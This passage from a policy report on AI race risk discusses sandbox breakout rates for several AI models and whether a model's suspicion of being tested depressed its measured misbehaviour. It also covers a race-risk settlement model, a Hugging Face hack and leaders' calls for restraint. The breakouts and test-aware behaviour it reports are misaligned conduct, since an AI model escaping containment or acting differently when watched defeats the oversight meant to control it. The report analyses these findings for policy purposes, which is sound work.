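There is no evidence that this is what happened. The two figures come from different tests, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Opus 5.5 also did almost as well in the sandbox as Mythos 5.2, the more suspicious model, so suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 39%. Suspicion may still have played a part, so a government deciding whether to trust a rival's system, or its own, should treat the 3.1% as an estimate with a large and unknown error.

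### More capable systems and the race risk

The risk from the race depends on how often a system misbehaves, what it could do if it misbehaved, how many copies are working, and how much time developers leave for checking the next system. Even an accurate measure of behaviour would therefore cover only part of the risk. Mythos 5.2's rate in the sandbox test was about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's. If companies gave such a model thirteen times as many chances to break out, the expected number of breakouts would be about the same, and each might do more damage because the model was more capable.

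The effect on a settlement can run opposite to the original argument. In the simple model's safer race, r is 0.10 and k is 0.05, and the surplus of 0.05 doesn't cover the 0.08 cost of a deal. Suppose better methods now halve the risk from any given system, but racing companies move on to one that is three times as dangerous. The race risk rises to 0.15. Rivals who agree to stay with the older system for the time being cut their risk to 0.025. The surplus is now 0.125 and the deal is worth making, although alignment methods have clearly improved. (This ignores what the rivals lose by waiting for the stronger system, which may be a good deal.)

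Rinehart accepts part of this. He notes that risk does not rise in a straight line with capability, and that the 2025 trend may not hold for much stronger systems.

The most visible event of 2026, a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, also pointed to rising danger. Duball attributes the September push for safety partly to the many cybersecurity incidents involving AI, above all this hack. Lawyers filed a class action against OpenAI over it, arguing that the autonomous nature of the incident was no defence. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. Models may have become less likely to misbehave on any one task even as the public sees the first serious incidents, because earlier models weren't capable of causing them.

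### Whether anyone used progress as a reason to race

Rinehart came closest to doing so. He argues that competition has pushed companies to build better alignment tools, and he borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that people discover what is safe by searching for it. On this view, stopping because the next step might be dangerous would mean giving up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. If so, a pause would raise k as well as lower r, and the surplus from a settlement would be smaller than supporters of a pause believe.

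That is a reasonable objection to stopping all development, but it is much weaker against Amodei's proposal, which would let companies keep building and testing models and give them longer to learn from each. Rinehart also wrote in April, before the July letter and both of Amodei's essays, so he wasn't answering them.

Huang made a related claim after the White House meeting, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that companies were creating technology to advance both. In this report's terms, he was saying that the safety tax is close to zero. If he is right, companies have little reason to slow down for safety's sake. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to companies in the race and would probably sell fewer if they slowed. Trump, who opposes new legislation, praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. Both men used the industry's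 good conduct to argue for light regulation, but neither cited a measured improvement in alignment.

The argument had some supporters in 2026, but it was not prominent in the public case against limits, and calls for restraint grew. The most striking example came in November, when Anthropic rated its newest model as low risk and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal limits on building the next ones. Amodei said he was worried about where rapid progress was heading, and a reassuring result on a current model does little to address that worry.

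The calls for restraint don't show whether better alignment had any effect on them, because capabilities, incidents, lawsuits and Anthropic's commercial position all changed in the same months. The calls might have been stronger if the test results had been worse. Governments, rather than the people making the calls, would sign a treaty, and they could have been growing more confident while engineers grew more worried.

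There is also no consistent record of how dangerous the parties thought the race was. Gan collects estimates that include 75% for development at full speed, 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These estimates come from different people answering different questions, so they can't show whether the perceived risk was rising or falling in 2026.

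A law like the one Amodei proposes would provide a better test. A company whose new model received a low risk rating would have a reason to request a shorter wait before using it, and the government would have to decide whether the rating was good enough evidence to allow it.
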